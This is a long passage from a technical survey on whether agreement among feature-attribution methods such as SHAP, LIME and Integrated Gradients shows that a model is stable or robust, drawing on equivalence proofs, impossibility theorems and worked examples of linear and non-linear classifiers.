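All three attributions are identical for every input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* and extended the result to DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which pass the score back through a network one layer at a time. SHAP gives the same attributions if unknown features are set to zero, because revealing feature $i$ then adds $a_i x_i$ to a linear score regardless of the order in which features are revealed.

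A match on a linear model, such as the athlete study's logistic regression, therefore reveals very little beyond the fact that the software works.

Some of these equivalences also hold for complicated networks. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which compute $\max(0, z)$. The standard form of LRP multiplies by the ratio of each unit's output to its input, while Gradient × Input uses the slope. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The two methods therefore return the same attributions on a network of any size whose only non-linear units are ReLUs. If the network also has no constant terms, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline matches them too. Agreement among the three methods on such a network provides no more evidence than any one of them alone, because their calculations are equivalent.

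Ancona and colleagues also found close agreement in a model that was not linear by design. They trained two networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and both were 87.3 per cent accurate. One was very shallow and behaved almost as if each word added a fixed amount to the score. All the methods gave equivalent results for this network. The other was an LSTM, a network that reads words in order and can make one word's effect depend on others. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients diverged on the LSTM.

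### Local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a more general account that covers non-linear models. They show that eight popular methods all approximate the model $f$ near an input $x_0$ with a simple linear function $g$. Each method solves a version of

$$g^* = \arg\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution $Z$ that defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how much $g$ differs from $f$ on the changed inputs, in either outputs or gradients. The attributions are the weights of the $g$ with the lowest loss. The table lists seven of the eight methods.

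| Method | Where it examines the model | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Extremely close to the input | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | The straight line from zero to the input | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | The end of that line nearest the input | Gradients |
| LIME | Copies with random features set to zero, with more weight on close copies | Outputs |
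| KernelSHAP | Copies with random features set to zero, with weights from game theory | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Copies with one feature at a time set to zero | Outputs |

Han and colleagues tested these seven methods on a neural network that predicted a country's life expectancy from 20 features. The explanations formed two clusters, one containing the plain gradient and SmoothGrad and the other containing the remaining five methods. On a linear model, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights themselves, while the remaining five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. The same division accounts for the pairs that consistently agreed on COMPAS.

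Each cluster also did better on a different test. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input were better at identifying features that the researchers could set to zero with little effect on the prediction. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad were better at identifying features to which they could add a little noise with little effect. Han and colleagues also prove that no single explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood of a model too complex for $g$ to copy, a result they call a "no free lunch" theorem.

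### Why methods disagree

Methods can disagree because they measure different quantities. Ancona and colleagues describe a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

Suppose an investor has put \$100,000 into one investment that returns \$1.05 per dollar and \$1,000 into a second that returns \$10 per dollar. The plain gradient ranks the second investment higher because each extra dollar there returns more. Gradient × Input ranks the first higher because it contributes \$105,000 of the final capital, compared with \$10,000 from the second. Both rankings are correct. The investor could use the gradient to decide where to put the next dollar and Gradient × Input to see where their money came from.

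In non-linear models, methods can also disagree because they evaluate the model over different neighbourhoods. On the flat function from earlier, for example, the plain gradient misses the rise that Integrated Gradients picks up along its path. Interactions between features also cause disagreement. If $f = x_1 x_2$ and both inputs equal 1, setting either one to zero removes the whole output, so Occlusion gives each feature 1. Integrated Gradients gives each feature a half, so that the two attributions add up to the output. Ancona and colleagues proved that no single set of attributions can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features unless the model is linear.

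Baselines are a third source of disagreement, and perhaps the easiest to overlook. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a neural network on artificial data from the formula

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

where $X_2$ has an average of 2. Consider a case in which $X_2$ is exactly 2. If the network has learned the formula perfectly, Integrated Gradients gives $X_2$ an attribution of 2 with a baseline of zero, and an attribution of 0 with the average as the baseline. The plain gradient gives 1. A feature can thus move from the top of a ranking to the bottom without any change to the model or the case.

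Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison and found the same disagreement about feature rankings for individual defendants. But when they compared attributions one feature at a time across all defendants, the methods that go beyond plain gradients correlated highly. Both can happen in a linear model. Moving the baseline for feature $i$ from zero to $x'_i$ changes its attribution from $a_i x_i$ to $a_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which subtracts the same constant, $a_i x'_i$, for every defendant. The old and new attributions for that feature still have a correlation of exactly 1 across defendants, but the ranking of features within one defendant's explanation can change completely.

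SHAP users must also choose what it means for a feature to be unknown. Suppose a model uses a patient's weight in kilograms, and the record also contains the weight in pounds. If the software replaces unknown features with values drawn independently from other patients, the column in pounds gets an attribution of zero because the model never uses it. If the software instead infers the unknown features from the known ones, the two columns share the credit equally. Both results are valid SHAP values for the same prediction.

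Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, turn these observations into a rule for comparing methods. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share four things:

- the definition of an absent feature
- the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
- the distribution of altered inputs

Two explanation methods can disagree because of the researcher's choices. The recommended first step is to check that both methods explain the same output and use the same kind of features. The next steps are to compare their definitions and baselines, and then to measure the error from random sampling. Only a difference that remains after all these checks counts as a substantive disagreement.

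By this standard, the low correlation in the diabetes study mentioned earlier is weak evidence against the model. Feature shuffling, which that study compared with SHAP and LIME, measures a feature's effect on accuracy. A feature can contribute a lot to individual predictions without making them more accurate, so there was little reason to expect a high correlation.

The rule makes consistency checks hard to interpret. Two methods that share all these choices are nearly the same method, so comparing them mainly tests the software and the number of samples. Methods that differ in these choices are more independent, but a researcher cannot easily tell what a mismatch between them means.

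### Training a model so that methods agree

Agreement also depends on the model, and a developer can train for it directly. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, did this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises differences between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on each training example, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. To measure the differences, the second term combines Spearman's rank correlation with Pearson's correlation, which uses the attribution values themselves. Exact ranks change in jumps, which standard training methods cannot handle, so the second term uses a smooth approximation of the ranks.

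They trained neural networks on bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity datasets, each with six or seven features. On the housing data, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 raised pairwise rank agreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56 per cent, barely above the chance level of 50, to 79 per cent, although neither method was used in training. On the electricity data, the gain in agreement came with a drop in accuracy of less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

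Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether training for agreement worked by making every explanation equally useless. They added random features with no predictive value and counted how often at least one of them appeared among an explanation's top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened in 11.8 per cent of cases after ordinary training and 9.1 per cent after training for agreement. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, the figure fell from 43.1 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The explanations therefore did not become uninformative, and in some settings they improved.

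The trained networks also became more linear. Schwarzschild and colleagues took planes through the input space, each containing three test examples, and fitted a linear model to the network's scores on each plane. The fit improved as $\lambda$ increased. We would expect this from the equivalence results, since the plain gradient can only match the average gradient along a path if the gradient stays fairly constant.

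But making a network more linear was not enough to produce agreement. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's parameters small, improved the linear fit by a similar amount but hardly changed agreement. The proof by Ancona and colleagues requires an exactly linear model, and a smaller average error on a few slices is a much weaker condition.

Schwarzschild and colleagues say agreement is useful in practice because the choice of explanation method then matters less, but they do not claim that it makes a model easier to interpret. Once a developer has trained a model for agreement, a high score mostly confirms that the training worked. The training penalty for disagreement applies to explanations of ordinary training examples and does not address noisy or attacked inputs.

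### Agreement as a test of explanation methods

Researchers have also used agreement to judge the explanation methods themselves. The practice became popular in natural language processing after Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights were poor explanations, partly because they correlated weakly with gradient-based attributions. Other researchers then presented higher correlations as evidence that they had made attention more faithful.

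Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested whether established methods would pass the same test. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two fast approximations of SHAP on five language datasets. One model was an LSTM that reads text in both directions, and the other was DistilBERT, a small transformer, which belongs to the same family of networks as today's large language models. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$:

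$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average $\tau$ between methods was 0.43 for the LSTM, 0.11 for DistilBERT and 0.27 across both models. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On one set of film reviews, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a $\tau$ of 0.87 for the LSTM but 0.05 for DistilBERT. The two models were about equally accurate on those reviews.

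Neely and colleagues argue that agreement is a poor test of how well these methods explain DistilBERT, and they reject the conclusion that at most one of the methods can be good. A ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. Some words may also have no correct order. If two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, for example, neither is clearly more important. Without a known correct ranking, they argue, a correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

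Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, replied that much of the disagreement came from how Neely and colleagues had measured it. In their example sentence, "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great", two methods assign nearly all the importance to "great", with attributions of 1.00 and 0.80. The other six words get attributions between 0.01 and 0.06, but the two methods rank them in opposite orders. Kendall's $\tau$ is −0.43, because 15 of the 21 word pairs are reversed, while Pearson's correlation is 0.99.

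This is a fair criticism of rank correlation, which gives the order of unimportant words as much weight as the order of important ones. Pearson's correlation raised the agreement scores in their experiments, but many stayed low for DistilBERT. On one set of film reviews, the score for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients rose from 0.10 to 0.20. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) report in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, a fuller version of their study, that Pearson's correlation gave similar results to Kendall's.

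A few large attributions can dominate Pearson's correlation, and its sensitivity to signs can help or hinder a comparison. For the two diabetes explanations above, Pearson's correlation is only 0.31, while the rank correlation is 0.83, mainly because the methods disagree about the direction of age's effect. Schwarzschild and colleagues give an example in which two lists rank every feature identically by size but have a Pearson correlation of −0.83. No single coefficient is likely to suit every purpose, so it makes sense to report separate measures of agreement on top features, signs and overall order.

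Jukić and colleagues also changed the models. They suspected that methods disagreed because the networks' internal representations of different words had become too similar, which would make it hard to trace a prediction back to individual words. They added training penalties that pushed these representations apart or kept each one close to its original word. For an LSTM that classified questions, Pearson agreement rose from 0.52 to as much as 0.98. For DistilBERT, which classified text as subjective or objective, it rose from 0.31 to as much as 0.57. The penalties usually had little effect on performance. However, one of them reduced the LSTM's agreement on film reviews from 0.72 to 0.64.

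The two sides differ over whether a prediction has one correct ranking of features. Jukić and colleagues assume it does, so when two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the investment example, where two opposite rankings both describe the same model exactly. It is more reasonable when both methods estimate the same quantity. Their experiments still show that some models produce much more agreement than others under the same methods, so differences between methods cannot fully explain how much explanations agree.

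As an alternative to agreement, Neely and colleagues recommended diagnostic tests in 2021, and in 2022 they suggested having people check whether explanations fit human intuition for the task. The second suggestion is risky because, as Ancona and colleagues had already pointed out, people tend to prefer explanations that match their expectations and may therefore reject a method that accurately reflects a model's strange behaviour.

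Agreement also varies between examples. Jukić and colleagues sorted examples by how the model had behaved on them during training, and found that explanations agreed less on the easy-to-learn examples than on the ambiguous ones. Low agreement on an example therefore does not mean that it was hard for the model to learn.

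## Does agreement between methods show that a model is stable or robust?

Inferring robustness from agreement takes two steps: from similar explanations to similar reasons, and from similar reasons to correct predictions on altered inputs. Each step combines two claims, so the full argument has four premises:

1. If several methods give similar explanations of a prediction, those explanations are faithful.
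2. A faithful explanation gives the model's reasons for that prediction.
3. The model has the same reasons at nearby inputs.
4. A model with the same reasons at nearby inputs keeps giving correct outputs there, whether noise or an attacker altered the input.

The argument needs all four, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

### Are agreeing explanations faithful?

The best case for treating agreement between methods as evidence that a model is stable or robust comes from the philosophy of science. Scientists tend to trust a result more when they can reach it by several independent routes, and philosophers call checking for such agreement "robustness analysis". The term refers to how well a result holds up across methods and is unrelated to adversarial perturbations.

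Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended that biologists treat the same problem with several models that make different simplifications, because every mathematical model of a population leaves something out. If the models lead to similar results, those results probably don't depend on any one simplification. Levins summed this up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) explain that the approach is attractive because modellers could derive true claims from models that are inaccurate or too simple.

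One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. Three models supported it. One allowed only distinct types of habitat, another allowed a continuous range of habitats, and the third included a simple model of inheritance.

Levins also described two models that agreed for a bad reason. The standard equation for population growth is

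$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r\,x\,(K - x)}{K}$$

where $x$ is the size of the population, $r$ is its maximum growth rate and $K$ is the number that the environment can support. This equation implies that a higher $r$ leads to a smaller average population, and so does a more elaborate model of predators and prey. But in both models a high $r$ also speeds up the crash when a population exceeds $K$, which nobody had intended $r$ to mean. Adding a term $-px$ for deaths from outside predators reverses the result. The population then settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which rises with $r$.

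Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explains the arithmetic behind robustness analysis. If each of $m$ independent routes to a result fails with probability $p$, they all fail with probability $p^m$. Three independent explanation methods that were each wrong 20 per cent of the time would all be wrong only 0.8 per cent of the time. Wimsatt warns that researchers who wrongly assume their routes are independent can end up with "illusory robustness".

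Explanation methods are far from independent. They explain the same model, and many use the same baseline or approximate the model with a linear function. Their agreement could therefore resemble that of Levins's two population models.

Wimsatt contrasts parallel routes with a chain of reasoning, in which every step has to succeed. If each of the four premises independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the argument would hold with probability $0.9^4$, or about 66 per cent. Adding explanation methods strengthens only the premise about faithfulness, and even if that premise became certain, the probability would rise to about 73 per cent.

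Philosophers still disagree about how different the routes to a result must be for their agreement to support it. In *Robustness Reexamined* (2025), Harris notes that Bayesian accounts usually appeal to probabilistic independence, and examines the limits of a newer account based on explanatory reasoning. On the newer account, a further route helps if it rules out another explanation for the agreement so far. For example, if SHAP and Integrated Gradients might agree only because they share a baseline, repeating one of them with a different baseline would test that. Lehtinen argues that robustness can confirm a result by strengthening its indirect links to evidence, without making the result highly probable.

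Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply robustness analysis to explanation methods. They argue that researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare against, so consistency is generally the only available check. Their first condition is the familiar one. Let $z$ be an input together with its prediction, and let $X(z)$ and $\hat{X}(z)$ be the explanations that two methods give for it. The difference between the explanations must be smaller than some tolerance:

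$$d\big(X(z),\, \phi(\hat{X}(z))\big) < \varepsilon$$

The function $\phi$ converts one explanation into the format of the other, for example by turning SHAP values into a heatmap.

Schuster and Boge also require the methods to disagree when they should. If two cases $z_i$ and $z_j$ are different enough, one method's explanation of the first should differ from the other method's explanation of the second:

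$$d'(z_i, z_j) > \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i),\, \phi(\hat{X}(z_j))\big) > \varepsilon'$$

They apply the same two conditions to whole models but allow some exceptions, because two different cases may sometimes have the same correct explanation. Each method must also pass a similar test on its own before its agreement with other methods counts as evidence.

The demand for disagreement matters because a method can give consistent results that don't depend on the model. Schuster and Boge cite a study in which several kinds of saliency map looked strikingly similar for trained networks and untrained networks with random parameters. Agreement among such maps could hardly be evidence of what the trained network had learned.

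*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Suppose two features are interchangeable in the data, so equally good models can rely on either. Two methods that both reported the average attribution over all these models would always agree, whichever model they were used to explain. But the paper proves that any ranking that stays the same across the models does no better than chance at ordering the two features in a particular model.

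With little extra work, a clinical study could compare the SHAP explanation for one patient with the LIME explanation for a very different patient. If they match as well as the SHAP and LIME explanations for a single patient do, the agreement between methods probably reflects the general importance of a few features.

Schuster and Boge's study is purely conceptual. The experiments they cite show that explanations failing their conditions are untrustworthy, but not how often those that pass are correct. Researchers could measure this where they know part of the answer in advance, as with the two random numbers in the drug-safety data.

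Developers can also produce misleading agreement on purpose. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that discriminatory models can be made to look fair in both SHAP and LIME explanations.

### A Bayesian example

Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that blood sugar is the most important feature in a diabetes prediction. An explanation method ranks it first 80 per cent of the time when it is the most important feature and 20 per cent of the time when it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 4. If the method ranks blood sugar first, the probability therefore rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If a second, independent method with the same accuracy also ranks it first, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94 per cent.

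Now suppose that the methods share some of their errors. With probability $s$ the second method simply repeats the first one's result, right or wrong, and otherwise it is independent. If both methods rank blood sugar first, the odds are multiplied by

$$\frac{0.8\,\big(s + 0.8(1-s)\big)}{0.2\,\big(s + 0.2(1-s)\big)}$$

| Chance that the second method repeats the first | Factor for the odds | Probability that blood sugar is most important |
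|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 81% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% |

A second method adds no information if it always gives the same result as the first. For example, Gradient × Input and the standard form of LRP are equivalent on a ReLU network.

Agreement between explanation methods is evidence of robustness only if it is more common among robust models than among fragile ones. Suppose that 30 per cent of models of some type can withstand a certain attack, and that explanations agree for 70 per cent of the robust models and 70 per cent of the fragile ones. Observing agreement then leaves the probability of robustness at 30 per cent. As long as the two rates are equal, this is true however faithful the explanations are and however many methods agree.

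If explanations agreed for 70 per cent of robust models and 50 per cent of fragile ones, agreement would raise the probability that a model is robust from 30 to 37.5 per cent. To raise that probability to 90 per cent, agreement would have to be 21 times as common among robust models as among fragile ones. A consistency check cannot provide these rates of agreement, because it does not test which models are robust.

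Agreement could even be more common among fragile models. Many methods necessarily agree when they explain a linear model, and in the earlier example of images containing lines, the linear classifier was much more fragile than the quadratic one.

### Does a faithful explanation give the model's reasons?

In some models it does. Suppose a model adds up a separate function of each feature, so that $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$. The usual form of SHAP, which fills in unknown features independently of the known ones, then gives feature $j$ the value $g_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $g_j$ over the patient population. This is exactly how much more the feature adds to this patient's prediction than it adds on average, and it seems fair to call that a reason for the prediction.

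When features interact, an attribution is only a summary. Calculating SHAP values requires an average prediction for every possible set of known features. With 20 features there are more than a million such sets, and SHAP condenses the results into 20 numbers, so many different models can produce the same values.

Faithfulness also doesn't make an explanation informative. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that an "explanation" that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful. It depends on the model and is true of it, but it gives the user no new information.

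SHAP values can also depend on how the model treats inputs that never occur. Suppose the earlier record, which lists a patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds, is rescaled so that the two columns are always equal. One model outputs the first column, $x_1$, and another outputs $6x_1 - 5x_2$. They make the same prediction for every real patient. Yet in the first model only the first column has a nonzero SHAP value, while in the second the two columns have large SHAP values with opposite signs. Both explanations are faithful, but it would be odd to conclude that there is strong evidence both for and against each of the second model's predictions.

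This dependence on impossible inputs can be useful. If each column had its own random error, the noise would change the second model's score almost eight times as much as the first's, and the large opposing attributions would be a warning of that sensitivity.

The premise is reasonable if "reasons" means the contributions of features relative to some baseline. But the rest of the argument works only if these contributions also predict what happens when the input changes slightly.

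### Do the reasons hold at nearby inputs?

Agreement between methods does show that a model is stable or robust if the model changes gradually. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, and the gradient of a smooth model is almost constant over a small enough region. But you can't tell from an explanation how large that region is.

The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, mentioned earlier, puts a lower limit on how wrong an explanation must be in some other neighbourhood. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of simple models, usually linear ones, that a method can use as explanations. The distance between the model $f$ and this set is the largest error of the best simple model:

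$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, x)$$

where $\ell$ measures the error at $x$. However well an explanation fits $f$ in one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. The proof is short. Since the explanation is itself a member of $\mathcal{G}$, its error must reach $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ somewhere, and one can choose a neighbourhood that contains that point.

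For $f(x) = x^2$ with inputs between −1 and 1, the best straight line is the horizontal one at 0.5. It is never wrong by more than 0.5, so its distance from $f$ is 0.5. A gradient explanation at $x = 0$ gives the horizontal line at 0, which is wrong by at most 0.01 when $x$ is between −0.1 and 0.1, but by 1 at either end of the range.

If $f$ is linear, the distance is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. For other models, the neighbourhood where the explanation fails could still be far from the input, so the theorem alone does not refute the premise about nearby inputs.

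*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about the region immediately around the input. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline examples. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

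The theorem concerns how a model's output depends on one feature within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously over a range wider than this interval, and some of the baseline values lie within that range but outside the interval.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest inside the interval with a simple function made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet this condition.

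Under these assumptions, every combination of an attribution for the feature and a local behaviour occurs in some model in the set, and every complete and linear method gives the feature that attribution in that model.

Bilodeau and colleagues then consider a user who tries to tell two local behaviours apart from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the user's chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. They prove that

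$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip already achieves a total of 1, so no test based only on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

If SHAP and Integrated Gradients use the same baseline, they can give a feature exactly the same attribution while the model's response to small changes in that feature could be almost anything. This is a serious problem for using consistency checks to show stability.

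For example, suppose two models each use one feature, scaled from 0 to 1, and predict disease if their score exceeds 0.5. A patient's value is 0.8. The first model's score always equals the feature, $f(x) = x$. The second model's score is the same up to a feature value of 0.801, then falls with a slope of −100 until it reaches zero, where it stays.

| | Straight model | Model with a cliff |
|---|---|---|
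| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SHAP, zero baseline | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Smallest change that reaches the threshold | 0.3 | about 0.004 |

The last three methods agree perfectly on each model, and no method in the table distinguishes the two models. But one model is about 75 times more robust than the other at this input.

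The theorem is about the worst case, and the outputs of trained models may rarely change so abruptly. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that, under a mild condition on the baseline, the attribution and the local slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs between a quarter and half of the time.

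They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and randomly chose 20 test examples from each dataset. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range to check predictions based on the attributions. These predictions covered whether raising a feature would increase the output and which features the output was unusually sensitive to.

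SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds small amounts of noise did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but all the methods were close to chance on images. These results are good evidence against the premise for SHAP, the method that every consistency study in Di Martino and Delmastro's survey used. However, the experiments changed one feature at a time, so they do not directly test the effects of noise or attacks that change many features at once.

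Plain gradients are an exception to the theorem because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient can always separate models that are sensitive to a feature from models that are much less sensitive to it, provided the changes in the feature are small enough. In the model with a cliff, the gradient correctly describes the effect of increases of up to 0.001 but is badly wrong for larger ones.

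Whether a local explanation is useful therefore depends on what the user already knows about the model. Günther and colleagues formalized this in 2025. They start with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of models the user considers possible and compare two subsets. The first contains the models that make the observed prediction at the input, and the second contains only those that also have the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the second subset is less complex than the first.

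To measure complexity, they use the ability of a set of models to fit random labels:

$$\text{complexity of } \mathcal{F} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\big(\sigma_1 f(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n f(x_n)\big)\Big]$$

Here the $x_i$ are $n$ randomly drawn inputs, and each label $\sigma_i$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A set that can fit any labels has a high value because it barely restricts what a model might do. The table gives the main results for gradients and SHAP.

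| Explanation | What the user knows about the model | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | It is differentiable and its outputs are bounded | No |
| Gradient | Its gradient has a limited size | No |
| Gradient | Its gradient has a limited size and changes at a limited rate | Yes |
| Gradient, with a guarantee that it changes slowly near the input | Its gradient has a limited size | Yes |
| SHAP | It is a decision tree of any depth | No |
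| SHAP | It is a decision tree of limited depth | Yes, for large enough $n$ |

The negative result for gradients holds because one can alter a differentiable function in a tiny region around the input to produce any gradient there, without changing the function elsewhere. A similar argument applies to SHAP values for deep trees. SHAP values at an input depend only on the average prediction and on predictions for inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A deep enough tree can fit almost any labels on the other inputs without changing those SHAP values.

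The positive result for shallow trees may mean little for the ensembles common in clinical research. A sum of hundreds of shallow trees is equivalent to one very deep tree, and Günther and colleagues prove only that SHAP provides some information about trees of limited depth. They don't show how much information it provides.

They also state that their negative results extend to any number of explanations, so a set of individually uninformative explanations is uninformative as a whole. If so, adding a second method or a thousand more patients cannot make a check informative when it starts with no restrictions on the model.

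### Do the same reasons keep outputs correct?

Di Martino and Delmastro's survey gives the natural argument for this premise. If a model gives correct answers "for the same reasons" on similar inputs, it has presumably learned something lasting about the disease. A model that relies on the stage of a tumour should not change its prediction because of noise in an irrelevant measurement.

This is true for changes to features the model ignores. But noise and attacks can also change the features it uses, and then the outcome depends on how close the score was to the threshold.

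Classifiers A and B, the two linear models from earlier that differ only in their constant terms, are an example of this. Their explanations are identical at the earlier input, where every feature equals 0.5.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, each feature | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × Input, each feature | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients, SHAP and Occlusion with a zero baseline, each feature | 0.005 | 0.005 |
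| Sum of the attributions in the row above | 50 | 50 |
| Score when all features are zero | −49.5 | −49.995 |
| Margin | 0.5 | 0.005 |

All these methods use either gradients or differences between scores, and the constant term cancels out of both. LIME's regression has its own constant term, which absorbs the difference of 0.495 between the classifiers and leaves the coefficients the same. Han and colleagues proved more generally that, for methods that match gradients, a perfect match determines the model only up to an added constant.

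Any measure of agreement between methods must therefore give A and B the same score, even though A's margin is a hundred times larger and the noise and attack described earlier affect B far more. This would still be true if the 10,000 weights were all different, because the two classifiers would still share every attribution.

A and B also satisfy the first three premises. Their explanations are faithful, they give each feature's exact contribution, and the weights are the same at every nearby input. Better explanation methods would not help, because the missing information is the margin.

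SHAP users can usually calculate the margin by adding the base value to the attributions, but researchers who compare feature rankings leave out the base value.

Explaining the predicted probability instead of the score does not solve the problem either. If each classifier converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic function, the gradient for each feature is about 0.00235 in A and 0.00250 in B. The conversion multiplies all 10,000 values in a classifier by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

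The plain gradient also does not meet Schuster and Boge's requirement that different models have different explanations. A and B have identical gradients everywhere, but they give different labels to about 45 per cent of inputs if every feature is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Schuster and Boge warn that a method can hide a model's vulnerability to adversarial examples if it explains nearby inputs alike even when their predictions differ. The gradient does this in classifier A, where an attacker can push the score below the threshold without changing the gradient.

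The premise also assumes that the original prediction was correct and was based on features with a lasting connection to the label. A model may instead rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no such connection. That model could rely on the same features at every nearby input and be wrong at all of them.

### What would repair the inference?

For a linear model, knowing the margin as well as the weights is enough to determine robustness and, for Gaussian noise of a known level, stability.

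For a non-linear model, the user also needs to know how quickly the gradient can change. Suppose the margin at the input is $m$, the gradient there has length $g$, and the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. A change of length $\|r\|$ can then reduce the margin by at most $g\|r\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\|r\|^2$. Setting this equal to $m$ and solving for the length gives a distance within which the decision cannot change:

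$$R = \frac{2m}{g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2\beta m}}$$

When $\beta$ is zero, the model is linear and the formula reduces to $m/g$. The table shows the guaranteed distance for a gradient of length 1.

| Limit on the gradient's rate of change, $\beta$ | Margin of 0.5 | Margin of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.232 | 0.0049 |
| 100 | 0.090 | 0.0041 |

A large margin guarantees less when the gradient can change quickly. In the model with a cliff, the slope jumps from 1 to −100 at a single point, so there is no limit on how quickly the gradient can change, and the formula guarantees nothing.

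Agreement between methods does not appear in the formula, though it might give some indirect evidence that $\beta$ is small. For example, if Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients agree, the gradient at the input is close to the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. But the comparison covers only that line, and an attacker can move the input in any direction.

Limits on $\beta$ are usually hard to establish for an ordinary neural network after training. Developers can instead design the network to keep $\beta$ low, and Günther and colleagues cite work showing that image classifiers can have low curvature and still be accurate. A limit on the gradient's length alone also helps. If that length never exceeds $L$, no change to the input shorter than $m/L$ can alter the decision.

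Another option is to use counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that gets a different label, such as "you would have received the loan if your income were \$5,000 higher". The distance from the original input to the closest counterfactual is the model's robustness at that input, and Günther and colleagues prove that closest counterfactuals are informative even for very rich sets of models. For A and B, they would be about 0.5 and 0.005 away. However, practical software usually searches for a nearby counterfactual and cannot guarantee that it has found the closest one, so the distance it reports may overstate the model's robustness.

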